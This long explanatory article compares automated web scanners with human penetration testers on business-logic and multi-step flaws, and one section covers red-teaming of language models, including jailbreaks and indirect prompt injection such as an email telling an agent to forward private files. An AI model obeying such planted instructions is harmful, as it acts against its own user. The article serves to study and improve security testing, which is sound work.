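# What automated attack tools miss that human adversaries find: from web scanners to the red-teaming of AI systems

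## What are scanners, penetration testers and red teams, and what does it mean to miss a flaw?

Security testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission, so that the owner learns about its flaws before someone hostile uses them. Both people and programs do this work. By 2010, researchers were comparing the two by having commercial scanning programs and human testers attack the same website and counting what each found. A second field has since developed for testing language models, the systems behind chatbots. People in this field have adopted much of the vocabulary of website testing, but they use some of it loosely, especially the word "automated".

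### Scanners and penetration testers

A black-box scanner is a program that tests a website from outside, without its source code, by sending prepared inputs and reading the responses. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) divides such a program into a crawler, an attacker and an analyser. SQL injection, one of the most common web flaws, shows how these parts work together. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a site pastes visitors' input straight into a query, a visitor can type characters with a special meaning in SQL to change the query and read or delete other people's records.

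The crawler starts from a few addresses, follows links from page to page, and lists every place where a visitor can enter something, such as a search box or a login form. The attacker sends each of these entry points values likely to trigger the types of flaw it tests for, mostly taken from a fixed list or generated by simple rules. For SQL injection, the simplest such value is punctuation that the database would treat as part of a command. The analyser then examines the page that comes back. A database error message suggests that the punctuation reached the database unfiltered, so the scanner reports a flaw. If no error appears, some scanners send an input that would make a vulnerable database pause, and time the reply.

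Any of the three components can fail. Doupé and colleagues point out that a scanner with a poor set of attacks might miss a flaw, but one whose crawler never reaches the page will certainly miss it. Scanners generally attack one field at a time and leave the others blank or fill them with a default value, so a form that requires every field may reject the attack before it can work. The analyser can only report a flaw that produces a symptom it can recognise.

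A penetration tester is someone hired or permitted to break into a system and report its flaws. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, describes penetration testing as work that "goes beyond automated vulnerability scanning" and tries to duplicate what adversaries do, within limits of time, resources and skill. *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications* (Pellegrino and Balzarotti, 2014) summarises a four-step routine from a standard guide to web testing. The tester first learns what the application is for by trying it out and reading its documentation. Next she works out the intended order of steps and the path that data takes through them. She then designs tests that break that order, for example by skipping an important operation. Finally, she creates test accounts, runs the tests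 and checks the results. An ordinary scanner does nothing equivalent to the first two steps and works only from a stock of inputs and a stock of symptoms to look for.

Human testers run scanners too, so the line between person and program is less clear than the definitions suggest. When studies compare humans with automated tools, "human" usually means a person using tools. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, recorded the screens of ten professionals testing a university network. Some started scans and came back later for the results, while others explored by hand as their scans ran.

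### Flaws that no single input reveals

SQL injection involves an odd-looking input, but exploiting a business-logic flaw takes only permitted operations, which together break a rule specific to the application. Rashid and Rath (2026), in *Refunded but Rewarded*, stress that the attacker sends nothing malformed and uses the system as built, but in a sequence or combination its designers failed to foresee. A common example is a shop that lets a customer enter the same discount code twice and takes the discount off twice. Pellegrino and Balzarotti contrast this with a customer putting the same product in the basket twice, which is normal. Both cases involve a repeated request and an ordinary page in reply, so they look much the same to a program without a model of the shop, while a person can tell them apart by knowing what a coupon is.

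A multi-step flaw appears only after several actions in the right order. Rashid and Rath found one on their own debit card. A customer could buy something, collect and spend the cashback, return the goods for a full refund, and keep the reward. Each step is harmless on its own, so a tester who tried them separately would find nothing.

The cashback case is also a business-logic flaw, and the two categories overlap a good deal, though not completely. On WackoPicko, the photo-sharing site that Doupé and colleagues built for their tests, a comment form let a user plant a script in the page, which is a standard flaw that scanners look for. But the script ran only if the user had logged in, written the comment and then confirmed a preview. To find that flaw, a tester has to get through the sequence and keep track of where it is, but doesn't need to understand the site's rules. To find the coupon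 flaw, a tester has to reach the checkout and also know the rule.

Web testers long regarded finding logic flaws as work for people. OWASP's *Testing for business logic*, a page in an archived guide from a non-profit foundation for web security, states that no scanner can detect these flaws and that testing for them "remains a manual art" that depends on someone who knows the business process and its rules. That was a rather sweeping judgment of the tools of the time, and Pellegrino and Balzarotti built a program to automate the four steps human testers follow.

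### Red-teaming, jailbreaks and AI agents

Red-teaming is attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find failures. The term is also used outside AI, but AI red teams often search for inputs that make a model behave in undesirable ways, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These failures differ from website flaws, which are usually defects in code that a programmer can point to and repair. A language model's failure is a response, and the same input may produce a different response next time.

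A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer forbids, such as giving instructions for building a weapon. The other main kind of attack, indirect prompt injection, requires an AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, email or a command line. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical agent as a model connected to a memory, to tools that fetch information or change things, and to an outside environment on which those tools operate. Strangers wrote much of what the agent fetches, and an attacker can hide an instruction in it that is meant to make the agent act against its user. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one of the messages might contain text telling the agent to forward private files to an outside address.

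In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user. Tests of either kind consist of scenarios, which are individual test cases that specify a task for the target, what the attacker controls, and what counts as success.

### Four things called "automated"

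"Automated testing" may refer to a black-box scanner. In AI testing, it often refers to a static attack set, a fixed list of known attacks replayed unchanged against every target. Most evaluations of defences against prompt injection work this way, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). The same paper describes an automated attacker, which is a program, often a language model, that writes, tries and revises attacks on an AI system without human involvement. The attacker in the paper did this for hundreds of rounds, changing its strategy according to how the target responded. An attack revised in response to how the target behaves or is defended is called an adaptive attack, whether a program or a person revises it.

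An AI penetration-testing agent, by contrast, is an AI that tests ordinary software. One example is ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues built and ran alongside their ten professionals. A supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module checks that each finding is relevant and reproducible before it goes into the report.

Much of the disagreement over whether machines can replace human attackers comes from treating these four as one. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection, one that marks the trusted text for the model and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The static attacks that come with AgentDojo, a widely used collection of agent scenarios, succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Their own automated attacker, which searched for wordings that worked, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Both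 kinds of attack count as automated testing, so a report that a defence passed or failed such testing means little unless it specifies which kind was used. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a gap in the same direction. Defences that did well against static attacks failed in up to 50% of cases under adaptive ones. However, the adaptive attacks were run on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable and the static ones on 420, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

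Automated attackers also differ from one another. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compares two on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An existing tool broke 2, and allowing it more turns did not seem to help. The paper's own attacker broke 6, with a budget of 25 queries to the target. These numbers are small, but a result of 2 out of 80 mostly reflects which attacker was used.

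*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) uses "automated" in a fifth sense, to describe people who used scripts. It analysed a public website where people try to break language models in set challenges. It counted all 347 cases in which a user brought some automation to a challenge as automated, although in 187 of them the user also worked by hand. On that definition, a result in favour of automation partly reflects the users' ability to program.

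### Counting what a test missed

A false positive is a reported flaw that does not exist. Doupé and colleagues watched some scanners enter a file name into a form, find the same name on the resulting page, and report that the site was leaking file names. Counting false positives is laborious but straightforward, because someone can check every report. In the university network test, eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings, while Lin and colleagues judged 82% of the findings valid for one version of ARTEMIS and 55% for the other.

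A false negative, or miss, is a real flaw that the test did not report. The false-negative rate is the number of missed flaws divided by the total number that exist, and that total is hard to know. This is one reason Doupé and colleagues built their own site with sixteen known flaws. They had considered using an old version of a real application with publicly known flaws, but rejected the idea partly because they could not have established a false-negative rate, since the application might also contain flaws that nobody had found.

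On a live system, nobody has a full list of the flaws, so a miss becomes apparent only when another tester finds more. The ten professionals on the university network, which had about 8,000 machines, found 49 distinct valid flaws. Most of the testers found the same two, but nearly all the other flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports. The two most productive testers had 13 valid findings each, so each missed at least 36 flaws that a colleague found. If either had worked alone, nothing in the report would have shown those misses. An eleventh professional would very likely have found more flaws.

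A full list of flaws makes no sense for a language model, because the model accepts any text. Testers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack succeeds. The two can differ greatly. Mulla and colleagues studied users who made 214,271 attempts, of which 1.97% succeeded. The success rate in the same records was 48.79% when counted by user and challenge, because people kept trying.

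Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how repeated tries raise the chance that an attack succeeds. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, the chance is 98%. The figure of 392 is from a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The higher-scoring method could use the best of 392 responses per request, while its rival had only one. A person with an afternoon and a program with ten thousand queries can also score differently because of the number of tries, regardless of which is the better attacker or how reliable the success check is (the test's method of deciding whether an attack worked).

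A low success rate is even harder to interpret when the attacker itself may have malfunctioned. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection and describes an attempt to test it with an automated attacker that learns from a reward for successful attacks. In most configurations the reward stayed at exactly zero, so the attacker had nothing to learn from and never improved. The paper concludes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and claims protection only against attacks written without reference to the model under test. If no attacker has broken a scenario, it may be safe, or every attacker so far may have missed a flaw, and the success rate is zero either way.

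## Which web flaws did scanners miss and people find?

In 2010, Doupé and colleagues tested eleven scanners on WackoPicko, which had sixteen planted flaws. Together, the scanners found eight of the flaws, while a group of students found fifteen.

### Eleven scanners and a photo shop

WackoPicko is a small, working online shop for photographs. Anyone can search it and sign its guestbook. Registered users can upload pictures, comment on other people's, and buy the right to a high-quality version. The purchase process includes a basket, a page with the total price and a box for discount coupons. Administrators have their own area with a separate login. Any visitor could exploit ten of the sixteen flaws, and the other six required an account.

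Five of the flaws were cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to include a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. Two were SQL injections. Others let an attacker run commands on the server, read its files or get into the administrators' area. The researchers also added obstacles for the crawlers, such as a calendar in which each day's page linked to the next day's without end. A scanner called Grendel-Scan ran out of memory trying to visit all the calendar's pages.

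Eight of the scanners were proprietary and three were open source, and prices ranged from free to $32,500. Each scanner tested the site in three settings, with more human help each time. In the first, it received only the address of the home page. In the second, it also received a way to log in. In the third, the manual setting, the scanner recorded the traffic while a person visited the vulnerable pages, uploaded a picture, bought one and used a coupon. The scanner then used that recording to run its tests. Most scans finished within half an hour, and the longest took six hours.

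Every scanner found the script flaw on the search page and the SQL injection in the login form in at least one setting, but none found more than six flaws in all. Human help made a large difference to some flaws. Six scanners found a script flaw behind a form made in Flash, an animation format then common on websites, but only in the manual setting. Price made less difference. Doupé and colleagues ranked the scanners with their own points system, which they admit is subjective. Burp, at about $190, scored the same 13 points as WebInspect, whose price started at $6,000.

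### The eight flaws that no scanner reported

Eight flaws appeared in no scanner's report in any setting. The table lists them with the reasons that Doupé and colleagues give.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Why no scanner reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable session number | Guess the number that identified a logged-in administrator, since it went up by one with each new session | The site issued the number only after an administrator logged in, and the researchers gave the scanners no administrator password |
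| Weak password | Log in as administrator with an obvious name and password | One scanner logged in this way but did not report it; the rest never got in |
| Parameter manipulation | Read any user's profile without logging in, by changing the user number in a web address | Only three scanners changed the number, and only one of them used a value that worked; none could tell which pages ought to require a login |
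| Stored SQL injection | Register under a first name containing a database command, which ran when a later page looked up similar names | Finding it takes an account; five scanners created accounts, but possibly none tested for this type of flaw |
| Directory traversal | Upload a picture with a label that made the site save it outside its proper folder, over other files | No scanner could upload a picture unaided, and only two could after a demonstration |
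| Multi-step script flaw | Plant a script in a comment on a picture, after confirming a preview | Most scanners could not post a comment unaided, and the one that later planted a working script did not report it |
| Forceful browsing | Open the paid version of a picture without an account, given its address | The flaw is specific to the application and hard to identify without the source code |
| Coupon flaw | Use one coupon repeatedly until the order cost nothing | Finding it takes some knowledge of what the application is for |

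The researchers gave the same site to a group of students they described as having "average security skills". These non-experts found seven of the eight flaws in the table, missing only the forceful browsing flaw.

The flaw the students missed is harder to explain. Doupé and colleagues attribute the scanners' failure to the flaw being specific to the application, but the coupon flaw is just as specific, and the students found that one. The paper gives no reason for the difference. My guess is that the coupon flaw was easier to notice. A price that falls to zero is hard to overlook, whereas a customer who opens a picture she has paid for sees nothing wrong unless she thinks to log out and try the same address again.

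The comparison has weaknesses. The paper covers the students in two sentences and leaves out how many there were, how long they took, which tools they used and whether they saw the source code. A group also has an advantage over any single scanner, although all eleven scanners together still found only eight flaws. The score of fifteen to eight also depends on which flaws the researchers chose to plant. If they had planted a dozen SQL injections like the one in the login form and a single coupon flaw, the scanners would have done very well. The score is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws scanners miss on other sites. The reasons for the misses are more likely to apply elsewhere, because they come from how scanners work.

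### Not reaching, not triggering, not recognising

The multi-step comment flaw illustrates those reasons best, because Doupé and colleagues could check which comments each scanner had left on the site. An attacker had to preview a comment and then confirm it. The preview made any script in the comment harmless, but the page that displayed the posted comment did not.

In the first setting, only two scanners posted comments. Hailstorm posted 25 and NTOSpider posted one, and both had to create an account and log in first. All 25 of Hailstorm's comments contained the same default text, so none could have exposed the flaw.

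In the manual setting, where a person had shown them how, all eleven scanners posted a comment. Seven posted only the text that the person had used. The other four varied it, and one of them, WebInspect, planted a script that worked. None of the scanners, including WebInspect, reported the flaw.

A scanner can miss a flaw for three reasons. It may not reach the flaw, because it cannot log in, upload a file or get through a form. It may reach the flaw but not trigger it, because it never sends an input that would work. Or it may trigger the flaw and not recognise that it has done so. These are roughly failures of the scanner's crawler, attacker and analyser, respectively.

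Doupé and colleagues suspect that a time-saving shortcut largely explains why scanners missed the flaw in the comments. Many scanners first send a few special characters and try the full range of script attacks only if the page returns those characters unchanged. The preview page returned them in a harmless form, so a scanner using this shortcut would give up on the field. This accounts well for the scanners that never tried a script, but less well for WebInspect, which did plant one. To report the flaw, WebInspect would have had to look at the finished page and connect the script there with the comment it had sent.

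Scanners also failed to recognize other flaws. NTOSpider logged in to the administrators' area with the weak password but reported nothing, even though the site's reply differed from its reply to every other login attempt. It was also the scanner that found a working user number for the profile page, and it didn't report that either. A person who got into an administrators' area this way would almost certainly recognize the flaw.

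The manual setting is a rough test of the first cause. If a scanner finds a flaw only after a demonstration, as six did with the Flash form, the problem was reaching the flaw. With the coupon flaw, the demonstration led the scanners to the right page, but they still missed the flaw. AppScan sent 329 requests to that page in the manual setting and Burp sent 314. Even if one of those requests applied the coupon a second time, the scanners had no rule for treating a lower price as a sign of a flaw, so thousands more requests would not have helped.

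Scanners that got past one obstacle often failed at the next. Five scanners created accounts, the first step towards finding the stored SQL injection, but only Hailstorm used its accounts to visit vulnerable pages behind the login in the first setting. After the demonstration, AppScan uploaded 324 pictures and WebInspect uploaded 166, but neither reported the directory traversal flaw. Three other scanners still could not upload a picture because their bundled browser or recording software mishandled the file. Repairing that software would have brought them one step closer to the flaw, but they might well have missed it anyway.

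The same causes explain why some scanners missed flaws that others found. In the first setting, six scanners missed a script flaw in the guestbook. Two did not treat the comment box as an input field, and two submitted only forms that a user had already submitted. Another left a required field blank, and the sixth filled in default text, perhaps because it was running in a fast mode. Only Burp found a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the server. The output never appeared on the page, so Burp sent a command that took a long time to finish and detected the delay in the page's response.

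### False positives

WebInspect reported 215 nonexistent flaws in the first setting, 317 in the second and 297 in the manual setting, where it also failed to report its own working script. The other scanners reported far fewer. AppScan reported 11 to 26, depending on the setting, and Burp reported one to six. Milescan reported none, but it found only three real flaws.

In most of the false positives, scanners reported that the site revealed where files were stored on its server. Some of these came from file names the scanners had entered themselves, and others from ordinary links within the site that scanners mistook for locations on the server's disk. WebInspect made both mistakes. False reports of more serious flaws were rare. Hailstorm and NTOSpider made three each, and w3af made one. But a person has to check the whole list to know that, and with WebInspect this meant going through some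 300 reports to find a handful of real flaws.

### Stored flaws, and the same site eight years later

In a second 2010 study, *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing*, Bau, Bursztein and colleagues ran eight leading scanners against a site of their own and against old versions of widely used applications with known flaws. They judged the tools promising as a group, but found that many did not detect the "stored" forms of cross-site scripting and SQL injection.

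In the simpler, "reflected" form of these flaws, the symptom appears in the site's immediate reply to an attack. In the stored form, the site saves the input and the effect appears later, possibly on another page or to another user. A scanner then has to look in the right place and connect the effect to the attack that caused it. This seems to get harder the farther the effect is from the input. On WackoPicko, ten of the eleven scanners eventually found the stored script flaw in the guestbook, where comments appear on the same page as the form. None found the stored SQL injection, where input entered at registration took effect on a different page.

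Khalil (2018), in *Why Johnny Still Can't Pentest*, reviews these results and says the scanners Bau and colleagues tested detected about half of the flaws in each of two types, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. The detection rate was much lower for some other types, including cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. Bau and colleagues tested scanners against known flaws and did not compare them with human testers, so their study doesn't show whether people would have found the flaws the scanners missed.

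Khalil's thesis also repeated the WackoPicko test with newer tools. It tested five open-source scanners and the professional version of Burp, the only product that was also in the 2010 test. Khalil ran each scanner with its default settings and again in a configured mode, which meant adjusting the crawler, setting the attack strength to maximum and, where the scanner allowed it, browsing to any pages it had missed. Both modes ran with and without a username and password.

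All six scanners missed the same eight flaws that scanners had missed in 2010. Five of the six created accounts, including 364 by Skipfish, but none logged in with an account it had created. Khalil infers that they created the accounts by accident when they sent data to the registration form. After a demonstration, Burp and ZAP could upload pictures and post comments, but neither reported the flaw in either function. Skipfish opened another user's profile by changing the number in the address but, like NTOSpider eight years earlier, did not report it.

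Scanners had improved only on the other eight flaws. In 2010 no scanner found more than six, while in 2018 Burp found all eight in its configured mode. WackoPicko had been public all that time, so scanner makers could have studied the remaining flaws and written checks for them.

False positives on WackoPicko were less of a problem in 2018 than in 2010. ZAP had the most, with eight in its configured mode with a login, and Wapiti had none.

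The thesis also compares these results with those on WAVSEP, a collection of 1,220 test cases with flaws of standard types and no obstacles to crawling. ZAP detected nearly 80% of them, and Khalil reports that the scanners in combination would have detected them all. On WackoPicko, the same combination missed half the flaws. Some of those were also of standard types, including a script flaw and a SQL injection, so the type of flaw alone cannot explain the misses. The scanners detected flaws of these types on standalone pages but missed them at the end of a process.

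Khalil also gives a more theoretical reason, which is that no scanner can find every flaw in every application because no program can decide every property of every other program. That result goes back to Alan Turing's proof about whether programs halt. It is true but doesn't explain much here, since the students had no general method for finding every flaw either, and they still found the coupon flaw. Khalil did not repeat the human half of the test, so the claim that people of average skill find nearly everything on WackoPicko still rests on one group of students in 2010.

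### Testing medical-records software by hand and by machine

In *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013) compared scanners with static analysis and two kinds of manual testing on three electronic health record systems. In static analysis, a program searches the source code for suspicious patterns. In systematic manual testing, the tester writes test cases in advance and follows them, while in exploratory testing she decides what to try as she goes.

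No single technique found every type of flaw, and different tools found mostly different flaws. Systematic manual testing found the most design flaws, which are mistakes in what the software was meant to do rather than errors in the code. Business-logic flaws are largely design flaws, so this result fits the one from WackoPicko. The automated techniques, however, found more flaws per hour.

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical-records system with almost four million lines of code. For the exploratory testing, 62 students on a graduate security course each spent three hours looking for flaws. For the systematic testing, students and researchers wrote 131 test cases based on a published security standard. The researchers also ran two scanners and two static analysis tools, then checked all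 the results to remove errors and duplicates.

| Technique | Distinct flaws found | Average flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 2.22 |
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 0.69 |
| Black-box scanners | 23 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 1.17 |

People found about eight times as many flaws as the scanners, but the scanners were given little starting material. One of them crashed if that material contained more than about six messages between browser and site, so the researchers gave both scanners recordings of only six test cases, even though the application was very large. A better-equipped scanner might have found many more than 23 flaws. About three quarters of the scanners' more than 3,400 alerts were false, but nearly all of the false ones came from one product. For the other, ZAP, 95% of the alerts were correct.

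The students also had an advantage, because they did their exploratory testing at the end of the course, after writing test cases for OpenMRS and running scanners and static analysis tools on it. Most had little security experience when the course began, but by this point they knew the system well. The hourly rate also somewhat overstates their performance, because each team reported its own figures and different teams often found the same flaw. The 62 students worked three hours each, or 186 hours in total, so the class found about one distinct flaw per student-hour.

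The figure for static analysis is not directly comparable with the others because these tools read the source code, which an outside attacker often doesn't have. Elder and colleagues also counted a weakness as a flaw if it could lead to a breach, even when nobody had found a way to exploit it. They report that exploratory testing found more of the severe flaws, though it found far fewer flaws overall.

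The students who tested WackoPicko found every flaw that the scanners found. On OpenMRS, however, each of the four techniques found flaws that the other three missed, so the scanners, even with their six recordings, caught some that 62 people had not. The size of the system is a likely reason. A few people can try every form on a small photo shop, but nobody can do that in three hours on a medical-records system. Scanners are good at trying the same few inputs on one form after another.

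## Can conventional tools be taught to find logic and multi-step flaws?

The scanners in the WackoPicko tests never reached some flaws, and failed to recognise others even after a person had led them to the right page. Researchers have since made good progress on reaching flaws. Recognising them is harder, because a logic flaw breaks a rule that the people who run the site often know but have never written down.

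### Getting through the steps in order

Suppose a flaw appears only after five steps, and the site offers ten choices at each step. That makes 100,000 possible sequences of five requests each, and perhaps only one exposes the flaw. Trying them all takes 500,000 requests. Skipfish, a scanner built for speed, can send more than 2,000 requests a second over a local network, so it could finish in about four minutes. But each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by ten, and with ten steps Skipfish would need about a year and a half. It would also have to reset the site after every sequence, because an order placed in one sequence would still be there in the next.

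A demonstration removes nearly all of this search. If a person records the five right steps, a tool can replay them and change one at a time. With nine alternatives at each step, it has 45 sequences to try. But someone has to demonstrate every process on the site, and the tool explores only close variations of each demonstration.

### A scanner that keeps track of state

An ordinary scanner treats a site as a set of pages joined by links. But the content of a page often depends on what the visitor did earlier, such as logging in or putting something in a basket. A site's state is everything it has stored that affects its responses. *Enemy of the State* (Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues, 2012) presented a scanner that works out a site's state from outside, without source code or a demonstration of how to use the site, though it needs a username and password if the site requires an account.

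The scanner relies on one observation. Suppose a visitor opens the home page, logs in, and opens the home page again. The second time, the page has a new link to a members' area. The request was the same but the response was different, so something in between must have changed the state. The scanner uses this as follows:

1. It browses one page at a time and picks its next request from the links and forms on the page it has just received. This takes it through processes such as previewing a comment and then confirming it.
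2. It compares pages by their links and forms and ignores the text. A new date on the page doesn't count as a change, but a new link does. Pages with similar links form one group, so an endless calendar counts as a single page.
3. When a repeated request returns a page from a different group, the scanner decides which of the requests in between changed the state.
4. It merges states that are really the same. A visitor who logs in and out twice seems to pass through five states, but there are only two. The scanner keeps two states apart if the same request produced different pages in them, or if they have no pages in common.
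5. It then attacks the forms it has found. Whenever an attack changes the state, the scanner looks for requests that lead back to the earlier state. If there are none, it resets the whole site and repeats its earlier steps.

The last step matters because an attack on a login form may log the scanner in, and further attacks on the form would then run different code.

For the third step, the scanner gives each candidate request a score:

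1 − (1 − (*t* + 1)/(*n* + 1))² + *b*/(*d* + 1)

Here *n* is how often the scanner has made the request, *t* is how often that request seemed to change the state, and *d* is how many requests ago the scanner last made it. The bonus *b* is 0.2 for requests that submit data and 0.1 for requests that only fetch a page. A login form submitted for the first time, one request ago, scores 0.85. A link that the scanner has followed nine times without effect, most recently two requests ago, scores about 0.22, so the scanner picks the login. This choice is a guess, but if the scanner later repeats the request many times and nothing changes, the request's score falls.

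Doupé and colleagues tested their new scanner on eight applications against two other scanners, Skipfish and w3af, with the simple download program wget as a baseline. The new scanner ran more of the application's code than the others on all eight. On a later version of WackoPicko, it ran 242% more code than wget, while w3af ran 101% more. On Gallery, a photo-hosting program, the new scanner ran 16.2% more than wget and w3af ran 15.8% more. The new scanner used w3af's attacks, so the difference between the two comes from how they crawl.

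Doupé and colleagues' scanner improved coverage more than it improved flaw detection. They report three flaws that only their scanner found, but it found none in five of the eight applications. One of the three was a simple script flaw in the comment form of a conference website. The scanner w3af had logged itself out before it got to the comment page. Skipfish reached the page but skipped its tests because the content seemed to vary at random, although Skipfish itself was changing the content.

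The scanner also could not test a site that other people were using, because their actions changed the pages too, and it could not follow links that load new content without loading a new page. *SpiderSapien* (2026) describes later crawlers that navigate sites using evolutionary search or language models, and *Unlocking User-oriented Pages* (2025) reports that a scanner guided by a language model doubled average page coverage. *WebMaze* (2026) reports that traditional scanners still often handle multi-step processes poorly, but this looks like an engineering problem that better search keeps reducing.

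### Why the coupon flaw looks normal

Suppose a shop issues a 10-dollar coupon meant for one use per order. A customer with a 40-dollar basket enters it four times, and the total falls to zero. Each time, the site returns an ordinary basket page, with no error message, delay or leaked data. The state-aware scanner might not even register a change, because it compares links and forms, and the price is text.

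If the customer enters four 10-dollar gift cards instead, the requests and replies look much the same and the total falls in the same way, but nothing is wrong. The coupon case is a flaw only because the shop's owner limits each coupon to one use per order, and that rule appears nowhere in the traffic between browser and shop.

SQL injection is different because no site wants a visitor's text to run as a database command, so a toolmaker can write that rule once and apply it everywhere. The 2010 paper *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, by Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues, uses the coupon as its example of a flaw for which such a general rule is difficult or impossible to write.

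Real software has flaws of the same kind. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Graylog, a program for managing log files. Ordinary users were allowed to create access tokens, which let a program act on a user's behalf, only for their own accounts. The flaw let them create one for an administrator, and the server sent the same success message in both cases. To tell the two apart, a test has to check who asked for the token and whose account it was for.

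Yang and colleagues collected 132 such flaws to test AI agents, which may infer a rule from context as a person would. The best agent succeeded in 23% of attempts. For every flaw, they had to specify the forbidden result, and people checked each specification against the flaw's published description, its fix and the code. Rashid and Rath also had to state a rule before they could call the cashback trick a flaw. Their rule is that a customer's rewards should never exceed what her net spending and the programme's terms entitle her to.

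### Inferring the rule from normal use

One way to supply the rule is to observe normal use of the application and assume that whatever always holds is what the developers intended. Felmetsger and colleagues built Waler, a tool that does this for Java web applications using their source code. Scripts first use the application as ordinary visitors would. A second program then lists statements that were true throughout, for example that orders got free shipping only when the basket held more than five items. Each statement might be a rule the developers intended or a coincidence in the recorded sessions.

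Both kinds turned up in an online shop called JspCart. For a page that adds shop settings, the tool inferred that the visitor must be logged in, must be an administrator, and must have one particular username. The first two are real rules, but the third appeared only because the recordings contained a single administrator. A tool that enforced it would raise a false alarm when a second administrator used the page.

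To remove such habits, Waler compares the inferred rules with the program's code. It keeps a rule if the program checks it on at least one route to a page, and reports a flaw if another route lacks the check. No code in JspCart checked for the particular username, so Waler dropped that rule. The menu leading to the settings page checked that the visitor was an administrator, but the settings page itself did not, so any registered customer who went straight to its address could add settings. Waler also keeps every rule that ties a logged-in user to the database records she changes. These rules exposed sites where users could edit each other's profiles or messages.

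On JspCart, the filtering reduced about 34,000 inferred rules to five alarms, all of them real flaws. Across twelve applications, eight of them student projects, Felmetsger and colleagues report 47 flaws and only a few false alarms.

However, the same filter hides some serious flaws. On JaCoB, a message board, the tool inferred more than 80,000 rules and raised no alarm, although the board ignored passwords entirely. Because no route through the code checked the password, none stood out for lacking a check. Waler in effect compares a program with itself, so it catches rules that developers enforced in some places and forgot in others, but misses rules they forgot everywhere. A shop that never checks whether a customer has already used a coupon would pass for the same reason. A person would probably notice the JaCoB flaw after mistyping a password and still being logged in.

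Pellegrino and Balzarotti worked without source code. They recorded the traffic of ordinary purchases in seven widely used shop programs, with six recordings for each setup. Their tool used these recordings to build navigation graphs, which map the steps customers took and their order. The graphs averaged 34 steps and 48 connections.

The tool then looks for patterns in the graph. Some operations happen at most once in any recording, though the graph contains a path back to them. Some steps always come in the same order, and some, such as payment, appear in every purchase. The tool also tracks values that the shop issues and the browser later sends back. It then tries to break these patterns. It repeats an operation that no recorded customer repeated, goes back in the middle of a fixed sequence, skips a step that every purchase included, or swaps in a value from another customer's session.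 For example, if some recorded customers had used a coupon once and none had used it twice, the tool would try using it twice.

This gives the tool a good list of things to try, but not a way to judge the results. Pellegrino and Balzarotti say that a method with no knowledge of the application can determine only whether a test ran. So they wrote a rule themselves, which says that when a shop confirms an order, the customer must already have agreed to buy the item from that shop and paid that shop the item's price.

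The tool generated about 3,100 tests, of which 1,892 ran to the end. In 909 of those, the shop displayed a purchase confirmation even though the payment broke the rule. Pellegrino and Balzarotti then checked the shops' order lists and accounts by hand. In 849 cases the page was wrong but the shop's records were right, so an attacker gained nothing. The other 60 (6.6%) exposed ten distinct vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before. Five of them let a customer pay too little or nothing. In two of the shops, for example, proof of payment for a cheap item also worked for an expensive one.

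The 132 tests that repeated a one-time operation, the kind that would expose the coupon flaw, found none of the ten flaws. The recordings covered only plain purchases, so there was probably no coupon to repeat. Even with a coupon, the payment rule might not have helped, because the logic the tool uses cannot add up the items in a basket and compare the sum with the payment.

One written rule about payment can cover many shops, though, because nearly all of them want customers to pay for what they take. *Detecting Logic Vulnerabilities in E-commerce Applications* (2014) defines correct payment in general terms and checks shops' source code against that definition, which revealed 11 new flaws. Coupon policies vary more, so someone has to find out what each shop intends.

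### Having a person write the rule

*Anota* (Wang, Görz and colleagues, 2025) has people write the rules from the start. It works with a fuzzer, a program that runs software on huge numbers of varied inputs and normally detects a problem only when the software crashes. A developer or security analyst adds rules to the source code as short notes, which might allow a section of code to run only if the user is an administrator, or forbid writing a password to a log file. When the software breaks a rule, Anota makes it crash so that the fuzzer detects the problem.

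One of the researchers tested this on 47 known flaws in Python software. The researcher knew the type of flaw in each program and could read the code and documentation, but not the report describing the flaw. Writing the rules took ten working days. After up to 24 hours of fuzzing per program, the system found 43 of the 47 flaws.

Two of the four misses came from missing rules, and the other two from not getting the program into the right state. In one program, the researcher wrote no rule against a risky login setting because they didn't consider it a security problem. In another, the permissions were too complicated for the researcher to write a useful rule. The third flaw required one user to invite another, who then had to register and send a request to change the first user's password. The fuzzer never reached this flaw on its own, but found it when the researchers supplied a valid invitation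 link. The fourth flaw appeared only under a particular configuration, and the system found it once the researchers had set that up.

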